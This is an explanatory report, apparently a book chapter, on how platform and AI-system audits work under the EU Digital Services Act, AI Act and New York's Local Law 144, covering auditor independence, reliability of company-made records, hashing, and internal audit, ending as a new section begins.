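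Solarova and colleagues object that all five techniques show only how a system behaves when it is tested. In an accounts department, a rule that two managers must approve large payments will probably work next month if it works today. But a recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a setting that changes someone's recommendations in May might have little effect by August. Solarova and colleagues consider this limit inherent in traditional auditing. That seems too strong, because an auditor could repeat the same check every month, although the platform would have to pay for the extra work.

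### The same rules, tested differently

Solarova and colleagues read four reports from the first round, about 180 pages. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors checked compliance with three rules. Platforms must give users some control over recommendations, including an option that does not use profiling. They may not show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. They also may not let advertisers target people by profiling them with sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions.

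| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not tell whether the settings worked throughout the period |
| No profiled advertising to minors | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate | Treated the age a user states as "reasonable certainty" | No opinion on the wider duty to protect minors |
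| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested that the system blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

EY used different tests for the same rule, so differences in strictness between firms explain only part of the variation. It checked whether YouTube's recommendation settings did anything, but for Facebook and Instagram it checked whether users could find the settings. Daniel Holznagel, who reviewed most of the first-round reports for the DSA Observatory, gives an example of what the easier test can miss. Campaigners had complained that the option without profiling on Facebook and Instagram was "non-sticky", meaning it did not stay selected, but EY did not mention this as a problem.

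Under the definition in the Meta audits, a 12-year-old who enters a false adult date of birth counts as an adult. Meta shows no advertisements to users who say they are under 18, so it passes this test easily, whatever it shows to children who lied. The definition has some legal support, because the DSA does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to identify minors. But Meta could already have other signs of a user's age, and an auditor who accepts the stated age does not have to ask what they are. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines under which self-declaration is not sufficient, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The guidelines are not binding and came too late for the first round of audits.

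None of the three tests for sensitive data would detect an advertiser who reaches people in a sensitive category indirectly. An advertiser who cannot select "people with diabetes" might still reach many of them by selecting an interest in sugar-free recipes. A list of permitted categories and a keyword filter both show that the platform has blocked direct targeting. To learn whether indirect targeting is still possible, an auditor would have to look at who sees the advertisements.

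Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received worse conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted that it could not assess something, while the other platforms received positive conclusions on matters about as hard to verify. The pattern comes from one report by one firm, so it cannot show that admitting such limits generally leads to a worse opinion. KPMG was right to be cautious, because under ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, an auditor without enough evidence should not give a positive conclusion. EY's positive conclusions are more troubling, since its published reports describe little evidence for them.

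EY may have had more evidence than it published. The researchers saw only the non-confidential reports, and they studied auditors' descriptions of their work rather than the work itself. They also advocate a different method, in which simulated users test a platform's behaviour from outside, so they have a reason to stress the traditional method's failings. They left out X, whose auditor was the most critical in the first round of audits.

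### Whose definition, and how deep a test?

Under EY's agreement with Meta for the Facebook audit, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, and Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The audit report quotes each legal duty, followed by Meta's definition if there is one. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

These definitions can matter more than the tests. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year, which brings a 24-hour block. An auditor can easily confirm that Facebook applies this rule, but most readers would rather know whether seven is too many. The report at least publishes the number, so others can criticise it.

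Holznagel argues that auditors cannot avoid interpreting the law, because the DSA asks them to assess compliance with the Act itself, not with a platform's reading of it. He thinks disagreements between auditors will help regulators and courts settle what the Act's words mean. An accounting firm could reply that it is not a court, and that a platform is unlikely to accept a failing grade based on its auditor's own reading of a word like "frequently". But auditors can interpret a rule in a way that readers can check. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, used published readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language.

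Auditors were most cautious about risk assessments. In its report on YouTube, EY says it inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons behind each rating, but does not indicate that it estimated any risk itself. The DSA also requires platforms to do a new risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that at least three audits, those of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None of the three identified a particular feature that lacked a required assessment.

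For anyone who hopes to learn about AI from these reports, the most disappointing part is how the auditors treat algorithms. EY states in its YouTube report that it gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. The auditors did look at some code and documentation where a specific duty called for it. EY, for example, compared the main factors in YouTube's recommender system with those YouTube discloses to the public. This is evidence that YouTube's description is accurate, but not that its recommendations are safe.

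Readers also have trouble judging how good the tests were. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* criticises the first round of assessments and audits for giving too little detail about data, metrics and methods. Holznagel makes the same complaint about individual tests. In one, EY inspected a submission made through Facebook's form for reporting illegal content and checked that the sender got a confirmation. EY does not report whether it tried different inputs, interfaces or test users.

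### Mostly positive, yet negative overall

KPMG counted the conclusions in 23 second-round audit reports, which platforms and search engines published in late 2025. Of the conclusions on individual obligations, 79 percent were positive, 15 percent were positive with comments and 6 percent were negative, down from 11 percent a year earlier. Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion.

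The EU's rule that one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative explains most of this gap. Suppose a platform has 40 duties and each has a 6 percent chance of a negative conclusion, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 40 without a negative is

0.94^40 ≈ 0.08

so 92 percent of such platforms would receive a negative overall opinion. The real figure was 83 percent, which is lower partly because failures cluster on some services. An overall opinion of this kind mainly shows that large platforms have many duties. The individual obligations are more informative:

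| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people what happened to their report of illegal content | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Offer recommendations without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors were far more willing to fail a platform for a late or missing notice than for a poor risk assessment. An auditor can count late or missing notices in a sample, but has to defend a judgment that a risk assessment is inadequate. "Positive with comments", the most common conclusion on both risk duties, is a convenient compromise. The difference could also mean that platforms assess risks better than they send notices.

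KPMG describes the second round as a steady improvement on the first. Platforms may well have improved, particularly at publishing the main factors behind their recommendations. But the three percentages add up to 100, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Facebook, Instagram and Zalando had the largest shares of such obligations. If auditors withhold opinions on the hardest subjects, the remaining conclusions will look better. Four services were new to the audits, and two others, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

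The count also depends on how KPMG handled audit reports in different formats. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in the first round, and had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every obligation within that article, so one failure could count several times.

KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress in the first round and TikTok again in the second, so its count includes its own audits. It also has a commercial interest in showing that audits lead to improvement. Anyone can repeat the count from the published reports, though it would take time.

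The third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026. When Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed them on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, some companies had not yet published theirs, so any totals would be premature. Most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which gives auditors a benchmark that the platforms did not write. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August to the list of services with the heaviest duties, so the number of audits will also grow. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and its auditor will have to work out how to test a chatbot.

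### Withholding an opinion during an investigation

Many of the missing conclusions concern duties that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations for this reason, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on their risk assessments.

The European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends this approach in many cases. It argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen, which could change the auditor's conclusion. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability, because an auditor who approved a platform's conduct could face professional or legal trouble if the Commission later found a breach.

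That fear is understandable. Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive overall opinion in KPMG's count. Agence Europe's *Four pornographic content platforms subject to formal investigation by European Commission* reports that on 26 March 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Stripchat and three other pornography sites were failing to protect minors. The broadcaster DW reports that the Commission also accused Snapchat, which had no negative conclusions either. These accusations are not final decisions and may rest on evidence from after the audits, but they leave the auditors in an awkward position that a disclaimer would have avoided.

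Holznagel considers the disclaimers illegitimate. In Holznagel's account, the auditors are refusing to assess a platform because someone else might later be better informed. Article 37 of the DSA contains no exception for duties under investigation. An auditor that worries about confidential information can still carry out the audit, because the platform may redact the published report. A platform that refused to cooperate might give its auditor grounds to stop, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.

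Holznagel's argument is stronger. Someone else might hold contrary evidence whether or not there is an investigation, and reasonable assurance doesn't require certainty. An auditor could give a conclusion on the evidence it has and warn readers that the Commission is investigating the same question. The EU's audit rules also require tests when an auditor has reasonable doubts, which can come from outside signs such as regulators' reports. Holznagel thinks the opening of an investigation is such a sign. If he is right, auditors should test more once an investigation opens, but in practice most have stopped testing.

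When an audit report gives no opinion on a company's risk assessment, the public can wait years to learn whether the assessment was adequate. KPMG's first report on TikTok, from September 2024, gives no opinion on whether the company had properly assessed its risks. In November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that it had not. The finding concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which TikTok's feed keeps recommending similar videos about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). An auditor with access to TikTok's staff and data could have given an opinion two years earlier. That opinion might have been wrong, but regulators and users could have examined it.

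### How X changed its auditor

FTI Consulting (2024) audited X between March and August 2024. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, but FTI does not follow the industry group's position and still gave its conclusions. It was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on risk assessment and risk reduction.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. It also criticised X's analysis of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to also consider that leaving the posts up might add to the risk. FTI could not confirm that X had kept the supporting documents for its assessment.

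A platform may reject its auditor's recommendations if it explains why. X did so in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). According to Albert, X cited the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Any platform under investigation could give these reasons. If they were good enough, the platforms under the most serious suspicion would have the least need to act on an audit.

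X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second round. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no opinion on ten obligations under investigation, including both duties on which FTI had reached a negative conclusion. BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 others. For another 14, it assessed only the design of X's procedures, because X had reported no case in which they were needed. One of these is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a network of X's size had no such users in ten months, and BDO does not explain in its opinion whether it looked for any.

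BDO's overall opinion was still negative, but only because of the ten gaps. BDO wrote that without them, the opinion would have been "positive with comments". EY faced the same situation at Facebook and Instagram and issued no overall opinion. FTI's conclusions also led to a negative result under the EU's rule, so someone who compared only the overall opinions would think X's two auditors agreed.

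One gap in BDO's report was that it gave no opinion on X's public archive of advertisements. About three months later, in December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, in part because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access.

Albert concludes that X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold its opinion. The order of events fits this explanation but does not prove it, since companies also change auditors over price or the quality of the work. Some EU audit laws require companies to change auditors regularly so that the two don't become too close. The rules allow any platform to replace a critical auditor in this way, which matters more than X's motive.

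### What the independence rules leave open

Google (2025) notes that platforms must undergo these audits at their own expense. They also choose the auditor. The DSA tries to protect the auditor's judgment with rules that Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, calls "substantial". An audit firm must have no conflict of interest, and in particular it:

- may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and may not do so in the next 12
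- may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row
- may not accept a fee that depends on the result

New York City's Local Law 144 bars auditors who were involved with the tool or have ties to the employer or vendor. But it sets no limit on how long an auditor may keep the same client and no waiting period for auditors who used to work for the vendor.

Both laws address auditors who would profit directly from a good result, but not auditors who want to be hired again. A platform is not allowed to pay its auditor more for a positive opinion, but it can switch to another firm the year after a negative one. Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish a summary of their most recent audit, so an employer with a bad result can also commission a second audit and publish that summary instead.

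Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York's bias audits for *Auditing Work* (2024), the companion to the search of 391 employers described earlier. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, because the law does little to define one, and auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. An auditor who depends on the client for both data and the fee is in a weak position to insist on more data.

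Some clients in New York paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Even if the auditor is honest, the client controls what the public learns, and no rule about auditors' finances would prevent that. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and auditors have a commercial reason to describe their competitors as less rigorous than themselves.

But there is good evidence that auditors are willing to criticize the companies that pay them. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for two years in a row. Pornhub refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive users to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning even though Pornhub was paying for the audit, and Pornhub kept FTI after the first bad result. The large accounting firms were also critical, given that most second-round reports contained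 at least one negative conclusion. Of the 19 services with reports from both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

So auditors can criticize a client that pays them. Payment may still affect which duties they examine closely, which definitions they accept and how they handle doubtful cases. Settling this takes an experiment, because published reports cannot show what the same auditors would have written if someone else had paid them.

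### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues carried one out in the Indian state of Gujarat and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, in which an auditor measured their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly divided them into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

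- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant
- technical staff revisited some plants without warning and repeated the auditor's measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Repeat measurements showed that the true figures were often higher and that about 29 percent of readings falsely appeared to comply. In the reformed group, false passes were about 80 percent less common, at roughly 6 percent of readings. The plants in that group then reduced their pollution, with the heaviest polluters making the largest cuts. The average reduction was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the differences between plants.

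Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the changes must have caused the difference. The trial shows that auditors reported more truthfully when they had no client to please and someone might check their work. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. A law that only moved the fee into a central fund might achieve much less.

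New York's bias audits resemble the Gujarat audits most closely, because both produce a number that someone else can check. The city could assign auditors from a list, pay them from a fund that employers contribute to, and have a second auditor recalculate a random sample of impact ratios from the original records. Employers would also find it harder to hide a bad result, because the city would know that the audit existed. These changes might not improve the tools, because Local Law 144 sets no limit on impact ratios, whereas a Gujarat plant that exceeded the pollution limit risked a penalty.

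The trial is a weaker guide to audits of very large platforms. A second measurement can show that a pollution reading was false. But if two auditors disagree about whether TikTok has adequately assessed its feed's effect on teenagers' mental health, no measurement can show who is right, so there would be no basis for awarding a bonus for accuracy. The alleged faults also differ. Auditors in Gujarat reported false readings, whereas critics accuse platform auditors of choosing easy tests, accepting their clients' definitions and withholding opinions. Repeating an easy test would give the same result, so it would not reveal that the test was too easy.

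Platform auditors also have more to lose. Most are international firms whose reports are public, and they could lose clients elsewhere after an embarrassing failure at one platform. But three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and they belong to the same industry group, which advises them on when to withhold an opinion, so a platform that wants a cautious auditor can easily find one.

If the Commission had assigned auditors at random, X could not have replaced FTI with BDO, though it might have been assigned BDO in the first place. To get either firm's opinion on X's risk assessment, the Commission would also have had to tell auditors that an open investigation is no reason to withhold an opinion.

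## Why is it hard to audit records the company made itself?

Even if the Commission assigned X's auditor at random, that auditor would rely largely on records that X wrote, stored and chose to hand over. The auditor of a hiring tool has the same problem, because the company holds the applicant data, the test results and the version history.

### What companies have to keep

Under Article 11 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write the technical file before it sells the system and keep the file up to date. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that someone can later trace what it did. The Act mostly lets the provider decide what the logs contain. It lists minimum entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition cameras.

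| Record | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file and declaration of conformity (AI Act, Article 18) | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on sale |
| Automatic logs (AI Act, Article 19) | Provider, if it controls them | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| Automatic logs (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployer, if it controls them | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
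| Documents behind a risk assessment (Digital Services Act, Article 34) | Very large platform | At least three years |

A company may therefore have to keep the technical file for years after it has deleted the logs. Suppose the hiring company's tool starts logging in March, the company deletes each entry after six months, and an auditor arrives the following January. The auditor can read the whole technical file but compare it only with logs from July onwards. If the tool treated older applicants badly in April and the company fixed the fault in June, the entries that would show this are gone. A regulator could argue that six months is too short for a hiring tool, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

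Companies also have a much larger number of ordinary records, such as test results, internal policies and tickets. A ticket is an entry in task-tracking software where engineers report a fault and record their response. Engineers usually write tickets to get work done rather than to satisfy an auditor, so tickets are useful for checking more polished documents.

### How financial auditors check a client's figures

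Accountants call this kind of evidence "information produced by the entity". ISA 500, the international standard on evidence in financial audits, requires auditors to evaluate whether such information is reliable enough for their purpose. Where necessary, they must get evidence that it is accurate and complete, and judge whether it is precise and detailed enough.

Suppose the hiring company exports its applicant records to a spreadsheet for its auditor. As in the earlier example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the tool passed 200 of the men and 180 of the women. But the spreadsheet leaves out 100 of the women it rejected. The women's pass rate then appears to be

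180 ÷ 900 = 20%

which is the same as the men's. To test accuracy, the auditor picks rows from the spreadsheet and compares each one with the original application. Every row is genuine, so this test finds nothing wrong, however many rows the auditor picks.

To test completeness, the auditor has to start from records outside the spreadsheet and check that each item appears in it. The employers that used the tool may have their own lists of applicants. One applicant in 20 is missing from the spreadsheet, so if the auditor picks 50 names at random from the employers' lists, the chance that at least one is missing is over 90 percent. The auditor should also read the query that produced the spreadsheet, because a filter that seems harmless, such as one that excludes withdrawn applications, could have removed the women by mistake.

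An auditor can check that a company's records are complete only if someone else has a list to compare them with. Financial auditors can often get one from a bank or a customer, but nobody outside an AI company is likely to know how many times it tested a model.

### Records that are missing

The DSA requires a very large platform to keep the documents behind its risk assessment and give them to regulators on request. Auditors in the first round generally reached positive conclusions on this duty, which Albert describes as relatively easy to audit. The exception was X's first auditor, FTI, which reports in *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) that it asked for the documents several times and did not receive them. FTI gave no conclusion because it could not verify that X had kept the documents or had ever created them.

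X may never have written the supporting documents, may have lost them, or may have kept them without handing them over. FTI's evidence fits all three explanations, but FTI states as fact in its summary that X "does not preserve" the documents, which would break the law. Someone who read only the summary would think FTI had evidence of a breach, when it only lacked evidence that the documents existed.

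Missing data can also have an innocent cause. X's transparency report of November 2023 left out five months of user numbers because of a technical fault, and the company later added them. That gap was easy to notice because anyone can count the months. An auditor would find it much harder to notice a missing test report, unless the company numbered its tests.

### Records that are wrong

TikTok gives users reasons for its video recommendations. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, compared these explanations with the behaviour of automated accounts they set up. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok explained 34 percent of its recommendations to that account with "You commented on similar videos".

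The researchers could spot this error because they controlled the account and knew what it had done. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provided explanations would have found nothing wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite the finding as an example of circular validation, in which auditors judge a platform using information from the system they are auditing. There is no evidence that TikTok's own auditor relied on these explanations. But if a platform can be wrong about whether a user has ever commented, an auditor should check its more complicated claims about its algorithms.

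Mousavi and colleagues also found that TikTok's explanations always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. Such a reason can be true without explaining why TikTok chose one popular video over another. X's reply to its auditor, FTI, has a similar weakness. Under each of FTI's first six findings, X repeats the same paragraph about an "internal control matrix" that links its safeguards to its legal duties, even though the findings include criticisms as different as a faulty contact page and special treatment for accounts with many followers. X also responds to each finding individually, and those passages are far more useful for judging whether it has fixed the problem.

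### Records written after the event

The hiring company's procedure requires a manager to review the pass rates every quarter. If nobody did the April review, someone can write minutes for it the week before the auditor arrives and date them April. Even if the review did happen, honest minutes written later are weaker evidence than notes made that day, because the writer knows by then which decisions turned out badly and what the auditor is likely to ask.

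Companies also correct their documents during an audit. FTI noticed that X's internal instructions for handling outside researchers' data requests left out a legal condition. Under that condition, a platform that asks a regulator to change such a request must propose another way to provide the data. X then added the condition, and its audit report describes both the gap and the correction. The correction was useful, and X made it before it had used the procedure for any such request. But an auditor who arrived a month later and saw only the new text might have assumed that it had been in force all year.

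Auditors can reduce this risk by looking at version histories, emails and tickets as well as the final document. If a frontier developer has replaced its safety framework, the auditors also need the withdrawn version that applied during the period under review.

Whether a company complied can depend on when it finished a document. X finished its first risk assessment in September 2023, although it was due in August. FTI wrote that X was therefore "non-compliant", but formally concluded "positive with comments", which the EU's rules reserve for platforms that complied.

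### Records chosen for the auditor

A company can mislead an auditor with documents that are all genuine. Suppose the hiring company tests its tool on random samples of past applications. The tool would fail on the full data, but the samples vary, so it passes one test in five by luck. If the company runs ten tests, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Suppose a company tests a tool ten times and gives the auditor only the report of a test that the tool passed. An auditor who repeats this test on the same sample will get the same favourable result. To discover the problem, the auditor would have to draw a new sample or find out about the other nine tests, perhaps from tickets or bills for computing time.

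When FTI audited X's safeguards, it had little control over what it saw. According to the audit report, FTI could not interview some of the specialists it needed, and the evidence it received was limited and partly redacted. FTI also reports that it had less evidence in some areas because X treated some information as commercially or legally privileged. X told FTI that it had assessed its data practices in a separate document, which FTI never saw.

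A company can have good reasons to withhold records such as legal advice about a pending case. The auditor then has to tell readers what was missing, as FTI did. However, Solarova and colleagues cite research that found large differences in how DSA auditors chose their samples and how openly they described them, and that some firms relied heavily on data that platforms reported about themselves.

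### Criteria chosen by the company

When FTI asked X how it knew that its safeguards worked, X said it measured how much content was on the platform that should not have been there, such as posts that users reported after X's systems had missed them. FTI found no other measure. Even an accurate count could be a poor guide to whether the safeguards worked, because a fall in reports could mean that X had removed more harmful posts or that users had given up reporting them.

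X's risk scores were even harder to check. For the sale of illegal products and services, its 2023 assessment lists five risks and five controls but does not link any control to a particular risk. It then halves the risk score, and an auditor has no way to tell whether the risk itself fell. According to X's audit report, X reduced scores this way in many of its assessments "without any material logic to support the reduction".

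Platforms can largely choose their own criteria, as Meta did when it treated a user's stated age as "reasonable certainty". More evidence can help an auditor who doubts that a record is accurate or complete. If the criterion is weak, however, more evidence only makes the auditor more certain that the company met it.

### Records written by AI

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea's factory in October 2025. In a warning letter dated 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA accepts that a company may use AI to help write documents but faults Purolea for not reviewing the results. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reports that this was the first time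 the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet the agency's manufacturing rules.

Purolea had also failed to validate its manufacturing process before selling drugs, as the law requires. When investigators pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it. Checking the AI's documents for errors might not have revealed the problem, because the agent had left the requirement out. A reviewer would have needed to know the rules independently to notice the omission.

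The FDA also criticised Purolea for relying on its suppliers' certificates of analysis without regularly establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. ISA 500 similarly requires an auditor to evaluate whether a client's spreadsheet is reliable enough to use as evidence.

This is a single case about drugs, and many of Purolea's problems had nothing to do with AI. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The case still matters for audits of AI systems because AI has made convincing paperwork easy to produce. A detailed procedure used to take a knowledgeable employee days to write, so its existence was at least weak evidence that such a person had thought about the process. An AI agent can now write one in minutes for a process that nobody at the company understands.

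If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent writes for this purpose. The rule is sensible, but an auditor will see only the reviewer's signature, which doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the document. One way to find out is to ask the reviewer why the document sets a particular limit.

### What a hash proves

A company can make its records hard to change without detection by sending a hash of each file to an outside time-stamping service. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from the contents of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different hash. The service can confirm when it received the hash without seeing the file.

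Suppose the hiring company records a hash of its spreadsheet on 10 January. The spreadsheet leaves out 100 rejected women and gives a 58-year-old applicant's age as 38. In June the auditor recalculates the hash and gets the same string, so she knows that nobody has changed the file since 10 January. But the match doesn't reveal the missing women or the wrong age.

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) suggests that regulators require a bundle of evidence before a company may use an AI system. Each document would have a hash and a time stamp, and software would check that every required type of document was present. Saparning argues that this "prevents paper compliance", but the design is untested. It could detect a missing or altered document, but not one that was already false when it was hashed.

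In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's product, which records what an AI system does and hashes the records as evidence of compliance with the AI Act's logging rules. They write that such records provide "immutable ground truth". But if a log contains a false record that a human approved a decision, the record is still false after it is hashed.

Even a log described as "immutable" can be altered without detection if the company holds the only copies of its hashes. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so removing an entry breaks the link to the next. But a company that controls the whole chain can remove an entry and recalculate all the hashes that follow. An outsider can detect the change by comparing the new chain with a later hash from the original, but only if they already have a copy of that hash.

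Time stamps are most useful against backdating. If the company normally stamps its minutes on the day of the meeting, an auditor will have good reason to question April minutes that were first stamped in December.

### Evidence recorded during training

Software can also collect evidence while engineers train a model. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) argue that most teams write compliance documents separately from the code, so the evidence is months old when an auditor asks for it. Their tool uses OSCAL, a data format from NIST that the US government already uses to authorise cloud services.

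The tool works in three steps:

1. A compliance officer writes each requirement in a structured file, with the measure, the threshold, the reason for the threshold and what should happen if the model fails. The tool can record the failure, warn the engineers or stop the training.
2. An engineer adds a few lines to the training program. As it runs, the tool records hashes of the data and the finished model, the versions of the software and details of the computer.
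3. The tool compares the results with the thresholds and produces a report, with a list of open problems if the model has failed any checks.

The researchers tried it on two systems. One was a credit-scoring model trained on a public German dataset of 1,000 records:

| Check | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of outcomes in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Ratio between men and women in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
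| Ratio between age groups in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
| Gap between men and women in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The tool automatically recorded the failure on age and opened a task to fix it, whereas an employee writing a report by hand could have left the failure out. But people still chose the thresholds, and the one for age is much more lenient than the one for gender. The file has a field for justifying each threshold, so a reader can at least ask why the two differ.

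The gender result shows that automatic records can also contain discrepancies. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a ratio of 0.818, which passes. They also give the underlying rates, which are 35.16 percent for women and 27.68 percent for men:

27.68 ÷ 35.16 = 0.787

That figure would fail. The two figures may come from different subsets of the data, and others can investigate because the researchers have published their code. A reader can find the discrepancy only because the record includes each group's rates as well as the verdict.

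The other test used a ready-made model that identifies 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The tool produced 37 results, broken down by patients' age and gender, without any change to the program that ran the model. This is convenient for a hospital that downloads a model, but the hospital can record only what happens after the download. A hash identifies the exact model the hospital received but doesn't show what data the developer trained it on.

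These tests show that the tool can handle two very different systems and produce files in the correct format, but not that the files help auditors find more mistakes. The researchers have not yet tried the tool on language models or recommender systems. The lead author founded the company that develops it. Engineers also have to switch the tool on, so a company could train ten versions of a model, monitor only the best one and give the auditor a flawless set of records.

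### Internal audit

Someone inside the company is more likely to notice what its records leave out. Listed companies and financial firms usually have an internal audit department, which checks how well the company manages its risks and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider how this could work at frontier developers. They point out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The Code lets each company decide who does the assessment.

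Internal auditors could examine three things:

- the models, including whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what a model can really do
- the systems around the models, such as access controls, logs and responses to incidents
- the way the company makes decisions, such as who can approve a release or overrule a safety team

Findings about models go out of date fastest, cost more than findings about decision-making, and require scarce specialists. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three releases between yearly audits. They therefore suggest checking some things more often than others.

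The main advantage of internal auditors is access. In principle they can read raw logs, search through tickets and talk to any engineer, while an outside auditor may get only redacted documents and a few arranged interviews. Internal auditors are therefore better able to find missing tests, minutes written late and selective reports. They could also question a weak criterion before the company publishes it.

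However, internal auditors still work for the company. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that an in-house team raises more doubts about independence than an outside firm, and suggest combining an internal head of audit with external specialists. Reporting directly to senior leadership may not be enough to give the team influence. The head of X's compliance department, which the DSA requires and which is separate from internal audit, reports directly to the chief executive. Yet FTI reported in its audit of X that the department had trouble asserting its authority. FTI also found too little evidence that senior management took an active part in decisions about risk.

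An internal audit report is also a record that the company made itself. An outside auditor can still save time by using it if she first repeats a sample of the internal auditors' tests and gets the same results.

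## What changes when reviewers examine the system as well as the records?

An auditor who can run the system can test it directly instead of starting from the company's records. She could send a hiring tool 500 invented applications, then resend them with each applicant's age raised by 20 years. If the tool passes 100 of the first batch and only 70 of the second, she knows that it treats older applicants worse, whatever the company's records show. The European Commission took the same approach when it had testers buy chargers and toys from Temu.

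Her result covers only the version she tested and applicants like the ones she invented. She still needs the records to find out how the tool behaved last April, and whether a manager saw the problem and left the tool running.

### Testing a platform with simulated users

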